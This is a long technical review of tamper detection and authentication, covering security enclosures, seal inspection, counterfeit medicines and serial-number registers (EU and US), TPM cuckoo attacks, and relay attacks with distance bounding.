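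Immler and colleagues designed the mesh to detect holes of 0.3 mm or more. They measured 115 covers and drilled holes in several. They conclude that such a hole, if unrepaired, spoils at least 23 of the 128 values. Each value contributes at least 3.46 bits of uncertainty, so an intruder would have to recover about 80 bits, which is too many to guess. Repairs reduced the damage. After the most careful repair, only eight values were still wrong, or about 28 bits, which a computer could search if the intruder also had all the other values. A second measurement, of absolute capacitance, still revealed the hole. Immler and colleagues say they can't fully overcome this limit without better materials.

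They also cooled and heated three covers between −20 °C and +60 °C. After compensation, a representative group of values drifted by less than 130 units, while the design allows a band about 500 units wide for each value. However, *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* points out that the error correction that removes noise from a PUF reading applies equally to changes made by a drill, so if it corrects too much, the device will recover its key from a damaged cover.

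Wrapping a mesh around a whole server is difficult. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, instead put two antennas inside the metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. Anything that enters the case changes the echoes. The system stores a reference measurement and compares each new one with it at many frequencies. If the signal strength at frequency k was a in the reference and is b now, the deviation is

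dₖ = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

which is 0 if nothing has changed and approaches 1 for very different signals. A doubling of the signal gives 0.2. The system averages the deviation over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

For ten days, a robot repeatedly pushed a 1 mm thick needle 40 mm into a running server through pre-drilled holes in the lid. The processor alternated between idle and full load, which changed the temperature and fan speed. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on the day. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108.

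The test had no false alarms, but only because Staat and colleagues chose a threshold that none of the normal readings crossed. A real operator has to set the threshold in advance. The test also left out 53 positions where the needle could have entered, nearly all in a part of the case that the two antennas covered poorly. More antennas might help. The system would also need a backup battery, since it has to treat any loss of power as tampering.

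Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, show how much the threshold matters. They inserted a thinner needle, 0.3 mm across, at 250 positions in a desktop computer. With a 7 GHz frequency band, the system detected every insertion. Such a wide band can interfere with other radio users, so they also tried a band of only 20 MHz, with a fan off and then on. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each of which a controller can switch between two states, and tuned it to cancel the fan's effect on the signal.

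| Condition | Random panel setting: false alarms | Random panel setting: missed needles | Tuned panel: false alarms | Tuned panel: missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 23.8% | 0% | 24.8% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83.4% | 6.9% | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Fan on, threshold reset to avoid false alarms | 0% | 77.0% | 0% | 22.8% |

An ordinary fan made the untuned system nearly useless, because it either raised an alarm most of the time or missed three needles in four. Tuning reduced the misses to about the level with the fan off, which is still more than one in five. The panel can also help against an intruder who transmits a signal to mask the intrusion, because an intruder who doesn't know the panel's setting doesn't know exactly what to transmit. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues calculated from measured signals that a secret setting could bring the share of missed intrusions below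 10% at the best frequencies.

### Seals and the people who check them

Most containers have no sensors, only a tamper-indicating seal, which is a strap, wire, bolt or label meant to show that somebody opened the container. "A seal is not a lock," according to slides from Security Laboratories (2010). To defeat a seal, an intruder has to get in without the inspector realizing it. Tearing the seal off doesn't defeat it, because its absence is a warning. Detecting tampering therefore depends on the inspector as well as the seal.

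Roger Johnston led a team that tested seals at two US government laboratories, Los Alamos and later Argonne. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reports on 94 seals, most of them in widespread use, and the team had found ways to defeat them all. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covers 198 more seals and 289 demonstrated attacks, at least one for each seal. The team defeated every seal quickly, using low-tech methods available to almost anyone. Price was a poor guide to effectiveness, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones.

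The Security Laboratories slides summarise results for 244 designs whose prices varied by a factor of 10,000. More than half were used in critical applications, and 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards, which check that nuclear material is used only for peaceful purposes.

These results show what a prepared specialist can do to a seal. They don't measure what share of openings a warehouse inspector would catch, and good training could raise that share. Johnston and colleagues found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, can often improve it dramatically, but that users almost never make them. Johnston (2006) argues in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that no seal is best for every use and that every seal can be defeated. The choice depends on factors such as the adversary, the container, and the staff and their training. Makers and users both tend to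 overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

Buyers often specify only the seal hardware. For shipments of weapons, explosives or classified equipment, guidance from NAVFAC, a US Navy engineering command, requires one of four types of seal: a strap with a ball end, two kinds of cable seal, or a bolt. It prohibits lead crimp seals altogether. A list like this rules out some poor choices, but two depots that buy the same bolt may inspect it very differently.

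New Jersey's voting machines are the best-documented case of poor seal inspection. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, watched a polling place close in 2004 and noticed numbered plastic straps on the ballot cartridges. Poll workers were supposed to copy the numbers into the official report. A colleague later obtained dozens of these reports, and Appel writes in *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008* that the workers had forgotten about half the time. Without a recorded number, nobody can tell later whether the strap is still the same one.

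This limits what even a perfect seal can achieve. The chance of catching an intruder is roughly

P = s × e × r

where s is the chance that the intrusion leaves a visible trace, e the chance that somebody examines the seal, and r the chance that the examiner recognises the trace. With s = 1, e = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the result is 0.4. Buying a better seal can't raise it, because s is already 1. Examining every seal would double it.

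After Appel reported to a court on the security of New Jersey's voting machines, the state added three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw cap for the November 2008 election. Appel writes in *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* that all of these belonged to categories that Johnston's team had already found easy to defeat. According to the Connecticut website CTVotersCount, New Jersey has had six successive sealing arrangements. In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, Appel (2011) calls the state's procedures "not at all effective". Extra seals add little if the same poll worker fails to check any of them, because e then falls to zero for every seal.

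For elections, Appel (2011) argues in *Why seals can't secure elections* that witnesses from the parties and the public must be able to learn what tampering looks like on the particular seals in use. The state would then have to publish its sealing procedure and let people debate it. Appel knew of nowhere that had tried this and was unsure whether it was practical.

### Genuine bottles with the wrong pills

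Even an intact seal gives evidence only about the container. In January 2022, a court unsealed a lawsuit in which the drug maker Gilead Sciences accused a network of suppliers and distributors of selling counterfeit versions of its HIV medicines. Gilead said the counterfeiters had refilled genuine bottles with the wrong pills and resealed them to look unopened, Fierce Pharma reported. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Gilead takes legal fight to ‘kingpins’ of counterfeit HIV medicine* (2022) reports that laboratory tests most often found quetiapine, an antipsychotic. One patient who took it reported being unable to speak or walk afterwards.

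Gilead identified 85,247 counterfeit bottles sold over two years. Pharma Manufacturing's *Gilead says $250M of counterfeit HIV drugs were sold* (2022) notes that the company also counts genuine medicine with forged papers or altered packaging as counterfeit, so the total doesn't show how many bottles held the wrong pills. A Gilead spokesperson said suppliers had bought many of the drugs from homeless or addicted patients, according to a report cited in Axios' *Gilead says ring of drug suppliers sold counterfeit HIV medication* (2022).

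Two owners of Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler that Gilead had also sued, bought and resold more than 28,000 bottles of black-market HIV drugs between April 2020 and September 2021. A jury convicted them in October 2025, and in March 2026 they were sentenced to a total of 38 years in prison. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, a group that campaigns against counterfeit drugs, says the case is under appeal. The Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced* describes a patient who lost consciousness for 24 hours after taking an antipsychotic from an HIV-medicine bottle. Weaver (2025), in the *Miami Herald*, quotes a text message between the owners about a bottle that had contained a different drug: "It was from Gentek and sealed." Gentek was one of their suppliers.

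Like the fingerprinted sneaker box, a genuine bottle can pass every check whatever is inside. A serial number on the label would match the manufacturer's register because the manufacturer did make that bottle.

A careful look at the seals would have caught some of these bottles. Gilead said in a later complaint against New York pharmacies, quoted by the HIV magazine POZ, that some resealed bottles had seals made of a different material from its own. Some of Safe Chain's stock was dirty or visibly open, and the Justice Department published a photograph of a partly peeled foil seal. One pharmacy returned such bottles. Pharmacies had reported wrong drugs as early as August 2020, but the owners who received these complaints were profiting from the sales and kept buying from the same suppliers for many months.

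Where the tag is attached also matters. A tag on the side of a bottle can survive a refill undisturbed, while one that spans the cap and the body has to break or come off when somebody opens the bottle. The second tag gives evidence only of openings after it was applied. If the packer put in the wrong pills, somebody has to test the contents to find out.

### What an assessor should ask for

Neither the terahertz tag nor ReSC has a measured detection rate for transfers, so an assessor should ask for a removal test. In this test, people who know how the tag works but did not design it move genuine tags to other objects. The staff who will check tags in practice then use their usual readers to check a mix of moved and untouched tags. Staat and colleagues similarly recommend that a third party with full knowledge of their radio system's defence try its best to defeat it.

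A test needs more transfers to support a claim of a higher detection rate. If a check detects each transfer with probability r, it catches all n transfers with probability rⁿ. With r = 0.95 and n = 59, that is just under 5%. So a supplier who catches 59 transfers out of 59 has good evidence of a detection rate above 95%, at least for the kinds of removal that the testers tried. Showing a rate above 99% takes 299 transfers without a miss. The untouched tags should go through the heat, cold and vibration of a normal journey before they are checked. The supplier should also report false alarms and missed transfers at the same threshold. Otherwise a low rate of one may hide a high rate of the other, as it did with the computer fan.

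For a seal, the assessor also needs to know who examines it, at which points on the journey, and against what record. An examiner who has never seen an authentic seal, or doesn't have its number, can confirm little more than that a seal is present. The procedure should also name someone to receive reports of damage who doesn't benefit from ignoring them. A manager can test the procedure by secretly adding 20 seals with known signs of tampering to the normal flow of goods and counting the reports. If staff report four, the detection rate in that warehouse is about 20%, even if the same seal did far better in a laboratory.

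## Enrolling objects and keeping a register of serial numbers

Enrolment, which creates the record for all later checks, takes roughly five steps:

1. Someone establishes what the object is, for example a carton of vaccine from a particular batch.
2. If the identity isn't part of the object, someone attaches it.
3. A reader scans the fingerprint or number, or the chip sends its public key.
4. Someone enters the identity and the description together in a register.
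5. An authority signs the entry.

The signer may never have seen the object, for instance if a company server signs whatever the packing line sends it. Whether the entry is true depends mostly on the first step, which usually involves no cryptography.

For prescription medicines in Germany, the manufacturer handles the whole enrolment. According to *securPharm Vorgehen in der Apotheke*, a guide from ABDA, the federation of German pharmacists, the manufacturer puts a serial number and a seal on each pack and uploads the printed data to a database. The pharmacy at the end of the supply chain checks the pack against that database. The manufacturer is in the best position to know what it packed, but the pharmacy is comparing the manufacturer's label with the manufacturer's record, and neither is independent evidence of the contents.

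### Why a false first record survives

Suppose a packer fingerprints a cardboard box of counterfeit sneakers and enters it as genuine. Every later scan will match, because it is the same box. Bayes' rule shows how little the matches are worth. If T means that the first record is true and M means that a later scan matches, then

odds of T after the match = odds of T before × P(M | T) / P(M | not T)

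The box keeps its fingerprint whether or not its description is true, so a match is equally likely in either case and doesn't change the odds that the description is true. Even after a thousand matches, the buyer has no more evidence about the sneakers than the first record gave.

Other enrolment errors show up later as false alarms. If a manufacturer prints a serial number but fails to upload it, the pharmacy's check will reject a genuine pack. ECA Academy's *Safety Features*, a note on handling such alerts, recommends verifying the upload before shipping, scanning sample packs before releasing the batch, and looking for the confirmation message from the European database. One scan is enough to reveal that a whole batch's data is missing, but if one pack in a hundred has the wrong data, 60 random scans have only about a 45% chance of finding an example.

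### How a register finds a copy

Anyone can copy a printed number, so a serial register relies on each number belonging to only one item. The manufacturer issues each number once and lists it as active. People scan it at set points on the item's journey, and the seller retires it at the sale. An invented number fails at the first scan, but a copied number passes until somebody retires it. After that, every other item with that number fails.

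If the copy is sold before the genuine item, its buyer sees no warning when scanning it, and the person holding the genuine item gets the warning later.

The register also can't detect a copy that nobody scans. Suppose one genuine item and 20 copies share a number, and each of the 21 is scanned with an independent probability of 0.05. A duplicate alarm needs at least two scans. With n items and scan probability p, its probability is

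P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The second term is the chance of no scans (0.34), and the third is the chance of exactly one (0.38). The alarm sounds only if there are two or more scans, which happens about 28% of the time. A single scan looks normal, although the scanned item is a copy in 20 cases out of 21.

When the alarm does sound, it doesn't show which item is genuine. In this example, the genuine item is among those scanned in only about 11% of alarms. In the rest, every scanned item is fake, so an investigator would be wrong to assume that one of them is real.

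Raising the scan probability p from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the chance of an alarm from 64% to 94%. A number copied only once is much harder to catch, because both items have to be scanned. The chance of that is p², or one in 400 when p is 0.05.

### Finding cloned tags in scan histories

Lehtonen (2009), in *How to Secure Supply Chains Against Counterfeit Products Using Low-Cost RFID*, an ETH Zurich thesis, modelled a counterfeiter's business and similarly concluded that the best way to improve existing technical measures was to check more products. Cheap radio tags are easy to clone, but a reader can identify many of them at once without a line of sight, so a warehouse can check them during normal handling. Lehtonen argued for moving from tags that are expensive to break to checks quick enough to do often.

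The thesis proposes two ways to detect clones. In the first, called synchronized secrets, the tag holds a secret number that the system replaces at each scan, keeping a copy in the register. A cloned tag starts with the same secret as the original. Scanning either tag changes its secret, so the other is left with an old one and triggers an alarm when it is next scanned. The method works even when both tags are in plausible places. But if the clone is scanned first, the genuine tag triggers the alarm. Lehtonen built a prototype with a standard type of low-cost tag.

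The other method needs only a serial number on the tag. It uses a statistical model of how products move through a supply chain, with a probability for each step. A move from a factory to its usual distributor is likely. A scan in Lisbon an hour after one in Helsinki is practically impossible for a single item, so two items probably have the same number.

In practice, though, tag readers miss some tags, and a gap in the scan history can make a genuine product's route look impossible. Lehtonen tested the method on a simulated pharmaceutical supply chain. The thesis concludes that both methods can reliably detect cloned tags when products are traced, but that incomplete scan data cause false alarms and missed clones. Another kind of product check has to catch the clones they miss. The evidence came from expert interviews, models, the simulation and the prototype, so it's still unclear how well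 either method would work against real counterfeiters.

### Europe's register of medicines

The European Medicines Verification System is the largest test of the simpler idea of retiring each number when the object is sold. Since February 2019, EU rules have required packs of prescription medicine to carry a seal and a two-dimensional bar code with a unique number. According to the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), manufacturers send their data to a European hub, which is linked to national databases. Pharmacies check each pack and retire its number when they dispense it, which the rules call decommissioning.

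Wholesalers don't have to check packs that come straight from the manufacturer, the marketing authorisation holder or a wholesaler that the holder has designated. This exemption is meant to keep the workload reasonable. The system wasn't designed to show where packs are, so it provides little of the location history that Lehtonen's second method needs.

For years, many pharmacies dispensed medicines without retiring their serial numbers. In September 2023, this happened with 26% of the medicines covered. Some pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that scanning set off too many possibly false alerts, which delayed them and annoyed patients. The operators' target was an alert rate below 0.05%, but in March 2024 the rate in seven countries was between 0.16% and 1.17%. The main causes were mistakes in the uploaded data, scanner problems and attempts to retire the same number twice. Six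 member states still let pharmacists dispense a pack that had raised an alert, generally on condition that they checked the packaging carefully.

The figures have improved since. Queirós, in *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation by the European organisation that runs the hub, puts the alert rate for December 2025 at 0.08% and the decommissioning rate at 90.01%. If a serial number is copied once, so that two packs carry it, and pharmacies decommission each pack with an independent probability of 0.9, they will decommission both and trigger an alarm 81% of the time. At the 2023 decommissioning rate, the chance of an alarm would have been about 55%.

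The system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, so an alert rate of 0.08% across all of them would produce about 11 million alerts. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates notifications for medicines authorised at EU level, confirmed 11 cases of falsification between 2019 and the Commission's report. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one case can involve thousands of packs and national authorities handle other medicines. But a pharmacist who assumes that an alert comes from a clerical or technical fault, rather than a crime, will nearly always be right.

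Good data can make alerts rare enough to investigate. Fimvo (2026), which runs Finland's database, reports a record low alert rate of about 0.01% for 2025, or about 45 alerts nationwide on a typical weekday with 450,000 checks. Germany's much larger system handled 50 million transactions a week in 2025, and manufacturers had uploaded data for 7.1 billion packs (ABDA's *securPharm*, 2026).

Coverage was still growing in 2026. Queirós lists Greece as joining in 2025 and Italy in 2026. According to Startmag's *Why digital healthcare is not taking off*, Italy's transition period runs until 9 February 2027, and Gimbe, an Italian health foundation, found that four of the nine measures needed to implement the rules were missing.

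### The American chain of records

Under the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act, sellers give buyers data on each package, including its serial number, and companies must be able to verify a number and trace a package back to its manufacturer. The US has no national register in which pharmacies retire a number when they sell the package, so if two pharmacies sell packages with the same number, no system automatically links the two sales.

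The law's deadline for electronic tracing was November 2023, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has repeatedly given companies more time. Exemptions ended in May 2025 for eligible manufacturers, in August for wholesalers, and in November for larger pharmacies. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* now lists 27 November 2027 as the end date for companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*, a law firm's note on this August 2026 extension, stresses that the extension covers only some of the requirements.

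Most companies now exchange the data. The Partnership for DSCSA Governance's industry survey, *DSCSA Implementation Survey Results* (2025), found in its September 2025 round that 93% of wholesalers and 70% of pharmacies routinely received complete data from at least 80% of their suppliers. But about four in ten pharmacies said they weren't actively assessing the quality and accuracy of the data they received. The 110 companies that answered may not be typical. The mix of respondents also changed between rounds, although the share of pharmacies that said this hardly changed.

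The FDA doesn't appear to publish a national alert rate like Europe's. The closest figure is from a June 2025 survey by the distributors' trade association, which found a median of 98.5% accurate data exchange for individual items, according to Regulatory Focus' *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August* (2025). At that level, 15 in every 1,000 items have missing or wrong data, mostly because of ordinary errors in packing and transmission. A counterfeit with missing or wrong data could easily be mistaken for one of these items.

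Enforcement has only recently reached pharmacies. JD Supra's *A Wrinkle in the Supply Chain* discusses the FDA's first inspection finding against a dispenser under the law. The finding, made in Texas, concerned product identifiers and whether the dispenser's trading partners were authorised.

### Four batches of false Ozempic

Counterfeiters have tested both systems with Ozempic, the injected diabetes medicine made by Novo Nordisk, which was in short supply in Europe by 2023.

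In October 2023, EMA announced that falsified pens with German labels had turned up at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. The packs carried batch numbers, bar codes and serial numbers from genuine packs, but the pens themselves looked different from the originals. When people scanned the packs, the system showed the serial numbers as inactive, which alerted them to a possible falsification. EMA didn't say why, but a register should show a serial number as inactive if somebody has already dispensed the genuine pack.

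The supply route did not show that the pens were fake. Those found at two UK wholesalers had come from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany, according to MHRA's *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023), a statement by the UK medicines regulator. The German and Austrian authorities found that the wholesalers involved in their countries had not followed required procedures, including security measures. EMA had no evidence that any legal pharmacy had dispensed the pens.

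The American cases came to light differently. FDA (2025) has published three notices on one page:

- In December 2023, the agency had seized thousands of units and told people to look for one lot number, NAR0074, with one serial number, 430834149057. The carton, leaflets, pen label and needles were all counterfeit, and the FDA was still testing the drug.
- In April 2025, it seized several hundred units with the lot number PAR0362 and serial numbers beginning 51746517. HealthDay's *FDA and Novo Nordisk Alert Consumers to Counterfeit Ozempic* (2025) notes that the lot number was authentic but the serial numbers weren't.
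- In December 2025, it announced the seizure of dozens of units with another authentic lot number, PAR1229. This time it gave no serial number to look for. On the counterfeit pen, the text "EXP/LOT" is to the left of the date and lot number, and on the real one it is above them.

In 2023, a single serial number was apparently enough to identify the counterfeits, and Novo Nordisk (2024) limited its offer to take back counterfeit pens to that lot and serial number. Thousands of packs sharing one number are the easiest counterfeits to catch with a register that retires each number at sale, because the second sale should raise an alarm. In April 2025, a pharmacist who checked only the lot number would have accepted the fakes, but checking the serial number with the manufacturer should have exposed them.

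In the December 2025 case, people could tell counterfeit Ozempic pens from genuine ones only by looking at the pens, because patients on Novo Nordisk's assistance programme had genuine pens with the same lot number. The FDA had six reports of adverse events for that lot and attributed all six to authentic Ozempic.

In both 2025 cases, the FDA learned of the counterfeits from Novo Nordisk. The FDA's notices don't explain how the company found the counterfeits, so they aren't evidence that American serial number checks worked. The European case is better evidence for such checks, because the EMA says the scan gave the warning.

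A scan can't show what is in a pack. When scanning exposed suspect packs of cancer medicine in the Netherlands, the Dutch health inspectorate didn't yet know whether the medicine was counterfeit or only the packaging was different. PackagingConnections' *FMD security scanning measures reveal fake cancer drugs* reports that the inspectorate treated the packs as falsified anyway, because they had left the legal supply chain and nobody knew how they had been stored or handled. A pack with a genuine number can also hold the wrong pills, as happened with refilled bottles of Gilead's HIV medicine.

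### Passports for batteries and other products

The EU is extending individual product records beyond medicines. From 18 February 2027, its 2023 Batteries Regulation requires an electronic battery passport for every new electric vehicle battery, every battery for light vehicles such as e-bikes, and every industrial battery above 2 kWh. A QR code links the battery to its passport through a unique identifier. The manufacturer must print or engrave the code visibly, legibly and indelibly on the battery, or put it on the packaging and documents if the battery's size or nature makes marking impractical.

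For other products, the Ecodesign Regulation, in force since July 2024, creates a general digital product passport. It becomes compulsory for a group of products only once the Commission adopts detailed rules for that group. Those rules specify whether the data carrier, such as a QR code, goes on the product, its packaging or its accompanying documents, and whether a passport covers a model, a batch or a single item. These choices limit how strong the binding can be, because a passport for a whole model can't distinguish one item from another, and a leaflet carrying a code can be moved to a different product.

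An engraved code is hard to remove, but anyone can photograph it and put a copy on a cheaper battery, where it will open the same passport. With medicines, a pharmacist might catch a copied code when retiring its number in the register. But a car battery stays in use for years after its sale, and under the regulation its passport ends only when the battery has been recycled. Until then, someone can find a copy only by noticing two batteries with the same identifier or by comparing a battery with the description in its passport.

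## Checking that the device that answers is the one in front of you

Unlike a printed code, a chip with a secret key can answer a fresh challenge. But a correct answer shows only that a genuine chip is working somewhere. A nurse who holds a phone against a temperature logger may be getting answers from a different device.

### The cuckoo attack

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs reports of which software the computer has started. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), Bryan Parno asked how users can tell that such a report comes from the TPM in the computer they are using.

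In the cuckoo attack, which Parno named after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own, malware passes off another machine's report as the infected computer's. In Parno's example, Alice has a phone or small fob that she trusts to check signatures. She knows that nobody has opened her computer, but it may still contain malware. When the fob asks for a report, the malware forwards the request to a TPM in a machine that the attacker owns, and returns a valid report of clean software. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't expose this, because it shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM. Alice believes the report and types her password into the infected computer.

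To find the faulty belief, Parno wrote the problem in predicate logic. The model has six axioms, in which p is a person, c a computer and t a TPM:

1. If the user trusts p, and p says that c is physically secure, then c is physically secure.
2. If t is on c, and c is not physically secure, then t is untrustworthy.
3. If t is on c, and c is physically secure, then t is trustworthy.
4. If t is on c, and t is trustworthy, then c is trustworthy.
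5. If t is on c, and t is untrustworthy, then c is untrustworthy.
6. If c reports that it contains t, then t is on c, or CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c).

Alice trusts herself and vouches for her computer, C. The attacker's machine, M, contains a TPM called T and is not physically secure, since the attacker can open it. Malware makes C falsely report that it contains T.

Alice's computer, C, is physically secure (axiom 1) and T is on C (axiom 6), so T is trustworthy (axiom 3) and C is too (axiom 4). But T is also on M, so T is untrustworthy (axiom 2), and because T is on C, C is untrustworthy too (axiom 5). The model therefore implies that C both is and isn't trustworthy.

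Parno considers the other axioms fundamental to the problem and concludes that axiom 6 has to change. That axiom means trusting a suspect computer to identify the TPM it contains.

### Replacing the computer's word

Cutting the network connection stops the malware from reaching the attacker's TPM, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction. Manufacturers kept TPMs cheap by protecting them only against software attacks, so attackers can extract the key from a TPM in their possession. Malware that already has the key can imitate the chip offline. Removing the malware first is circular, because the user needs the TPM's report to find out whether there is any.

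Parno therefore looks for better evidence that t is on c. It can come from a secure wired connection, or from a trusted person:

TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

| Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A dedicated port wired to the TPM | Manufacturers would have to agree on a new connector |
| An existing port, such as USB | Software on the computer controls the path to the TPM |
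| A button that starts trusted code | The user has to press it before connecting the fob |
| A hash of the TPM's key in a bar code on the case | Someone can cover or replace the label |
| The same hash as letters and digits | The user has to type a long string correctly |
| Start-up firmware that displays the key | Nothing shows the user that the firmware is trustworthy |
| A third party's certificate naming the computer | The third party needs its own way to establish the link |

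Parno thinks the dedicated port is the most secure remedy, but unlikely to be adopted because of its cost and the cooperation it requires. Of the remedies manufacturers could plausibly introduce, Parno prefers the typed hash, because it needs only a simple checking device. A printed hash is still a label, so it binds the TPM to the case only if the right person applied it and nobody has changed it since. Proof of Cloud, a project that vouches for servers in data centres, also relies on trusted people.

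The user also needs a reason to trust the fob. McCune, Perrig and colleagues argue in *Turtles All The Way Down* that a user needs one simple checking device to start from. They admit that they have no satisfactory way to show that this device is itself sound. They recommend connecting it by cable, so that the user can see which computer it is connected to, but note that this computer could still relay the device's question to another one.

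### Relay attacks and distance bounding

In 1976, the mathematician John Conway described how a little girl could play two chess grandmasters by post and either win one game or draw both, by sending each one's moves to the other. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio applied this relaying strategy to authentication in 1987, as *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) recounts. The attack became known as mafia fraud, a term now largely interchangeable with "relay attack".

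A relay can succeed without breaking any cryptography if it delivers the answer before the verifier stops waiting. The standard for contactless cards lets a card that needs more time request a wait of up to 4.949 seconds, which is long enough to relay messages over thousands of kilometres.

Keyless cars have the same problem. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) reports that Francillon, Danev and Capkun tested ten cars from eight manufacturers and could unlock and start them with the key up to 50 metres away. The cars checked that they could communicate with the right key and treated that as proof that the key was nearby.

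Desmedt and colleagues also suggested a defence, which is to time the reply. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) credits Brands and Chaum with the first such protocol, in 1994. In distance bounding, the verifier sends an unpredictable challenge, often a single bit, and the device replies immediately with a bit that depends on the challenge and a secret. If the reply takes time t, of which the device needs at least t₀ for processing, its distance d satisfies

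d ≤ v(t − t₀) / 2

where v is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the journey there and back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of this speed, so the same delay corresponds to a shorter distance.

| Unexplained delay | Maximum distance in air | Maximum distance in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | 100 m |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
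| Half a second | 75,000 km | 50,000 km |

A verifier should use the figure for air unless it knows that an attacker can't send signals by radio. The signal also has to travel at close to the speed of light. If the verifier timed ultrasound, an attacker could carry the message most of the way by radio and make a distant device appear close.

A relay adds delay, so a fast reply is evidence that the device is close. If the reply is slow, the device itself may just be slow.

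An attacker could also guess the reply before the genuine device can send it. Guessing one bit works half the time, so guessing 32 in a row works about once in four billion attempts. But in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, an attacker who questions the genuine device in advance can get each round right with probability 3/4. The chance of passing 32 rounds is then about one in 10,000, so the verifier needs more rounds for the same protection. Researchers have broken many other published protocols.

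In mafia fraud, the owner of the genuine device is an unwitting victim, but in terrorist fraud the owner helps the attacker pass the check without revealing the secret key. A supplier who wants to mislead a buyer could do the same, so a buyer should ask whether a protocol was designed to withstand a dishonest owner.

### Timing a TPM

Parno concluded that distance bounding wasn't feasible for the TPMs he considered, because the operations that identify them took half a second or more, and the time varied considerably, both between brands and for the same chip. A verifier can subtract the expected signing time, but not the variation. If the signing time varies by 10 milliseconds, the chip could be 1,500 km away, since light can travel there and back in that time.

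In *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011), Fink, Sherman and colleagues tried to check that the device answering a user is the public kiosk, such as a voting terminal, in front of them. Their attacker takes away the genuine kiosk, puts an imposter in its place and forwards the user's questions to the original. The user knows the genuine kiosk's public key, but neither that nor a printed hash of the key would expose the attack, because the genuine kiosk's TPM is still answering from another location.

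In a protocol by Fink and colleagues, a smart card requests a series of signed reports from the TPM. The TPM also signs its own clock time at the start and end of the series, and the card compares the elapsed time with times measured earlier on a kiosk known to be genuine. One run of 200 exchanges between a computer and its TPM took about 149 seconds. From the variation between runs, the researchers calculated that an extra delay of more than 0.82 milliseconds per run would be detectable at the 95% confidence level. An attacker would have to forward about 1.5 megabytes within that time, which takes a link of 14.8 gigabits per second. The researchers reasoned that this would require a cable, which somebody inspecting the kiosk could see.

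The limit would also restrict how far away the kiosk could be. Spread over 200 exchanges, 0.82 milliseconds is about 4 microseconds each, so even a signal travelling at the speed of light couldn't make the round trip to a kiosk more than about 600 metres away.

However, the calculation used only the largest cluster of timings. In the TPM data that Fink and colleagues printed, 46 of 398 runs took at least 4 milliseconds longer than that cluster, probably because the operating system interrupted them. With a limit of 0.82 milliseconds, about 12% of honest runs would raise an alarm. The smart card timings were worse, falling into two clusters of almost equal size, 0.6 seconds apart. A limit loose enough to accept both would let an attacker use a link of about 20 megabits per second, which is ordinary broadband. Fink and colleagues acknowledged that false alarms were likely. They timed the smart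 card and the TPM separately, so they never tested the complete path or an actual relay.

Ozga, Faqeh and colleagues (2022), in *SYNERGÍA*, consider timing a TPM impractical in a busy data centre and identify it with a secret instead. While the server is starting, a small protected program generates a random number φ and adds it to one of the TPM's registers:

new value = H(old value ‖ φ)

where H is a hash function. Software can't write a chosen value into the register, and nobody can work out φ from the result, so an attacker can't reproduce the value in another TPM. The program stores the expected value in a file that only the same program on the same processor can open. When the server is running, the program reads the register again. If the value matches, it is communicating with the TPM that was present at start-up. Ozga and colleagues proved with an automated tool that the protocol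 resists the cuckoo attack.

The proof relies on the processor's security features and on nobody tampering with the hardware, so the server has to be in a guarded building. To check that it is there, the program times its messages to a trusted beacon, a device in the data centre that returns signed time stamps. Ozga and colleagues cite an average round trip of 264 microseconds between two machines on the same network, but their sample policy accepts up to 2 milliseconds. In that time, a signal could travel 200 km through fibre and back. The 2-millisecond limit therefore works only if an attacker's network is much slower than light. Landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places, apply similar timing to AI chips.

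### Measuring metres by radio

Car keys and door locks need a distance limit of a few metres, so their clocks have to be accurate to nanoseconds. Many phones and cars contain ultra-wideband chips, which measure distance with very short radio pulses. IEEE 802.15.4z, a 2020 addition to the radio standard, was meant to stop attackers from making a device appear closer than it is.

*Ghost Peak* (2021) reports the first practical attack on the standard's high-rate mode. Devices 12 metres apart measured their distance as zero in up to 4% of attempts. If attempts are independent and a lock opens after any single short measurement, an attacker succeeding at the 4% rate has an even chance of opening it within 17 attempts. Requiring three short measurements in a row reduces the chance per attempt to about one in 16,000.

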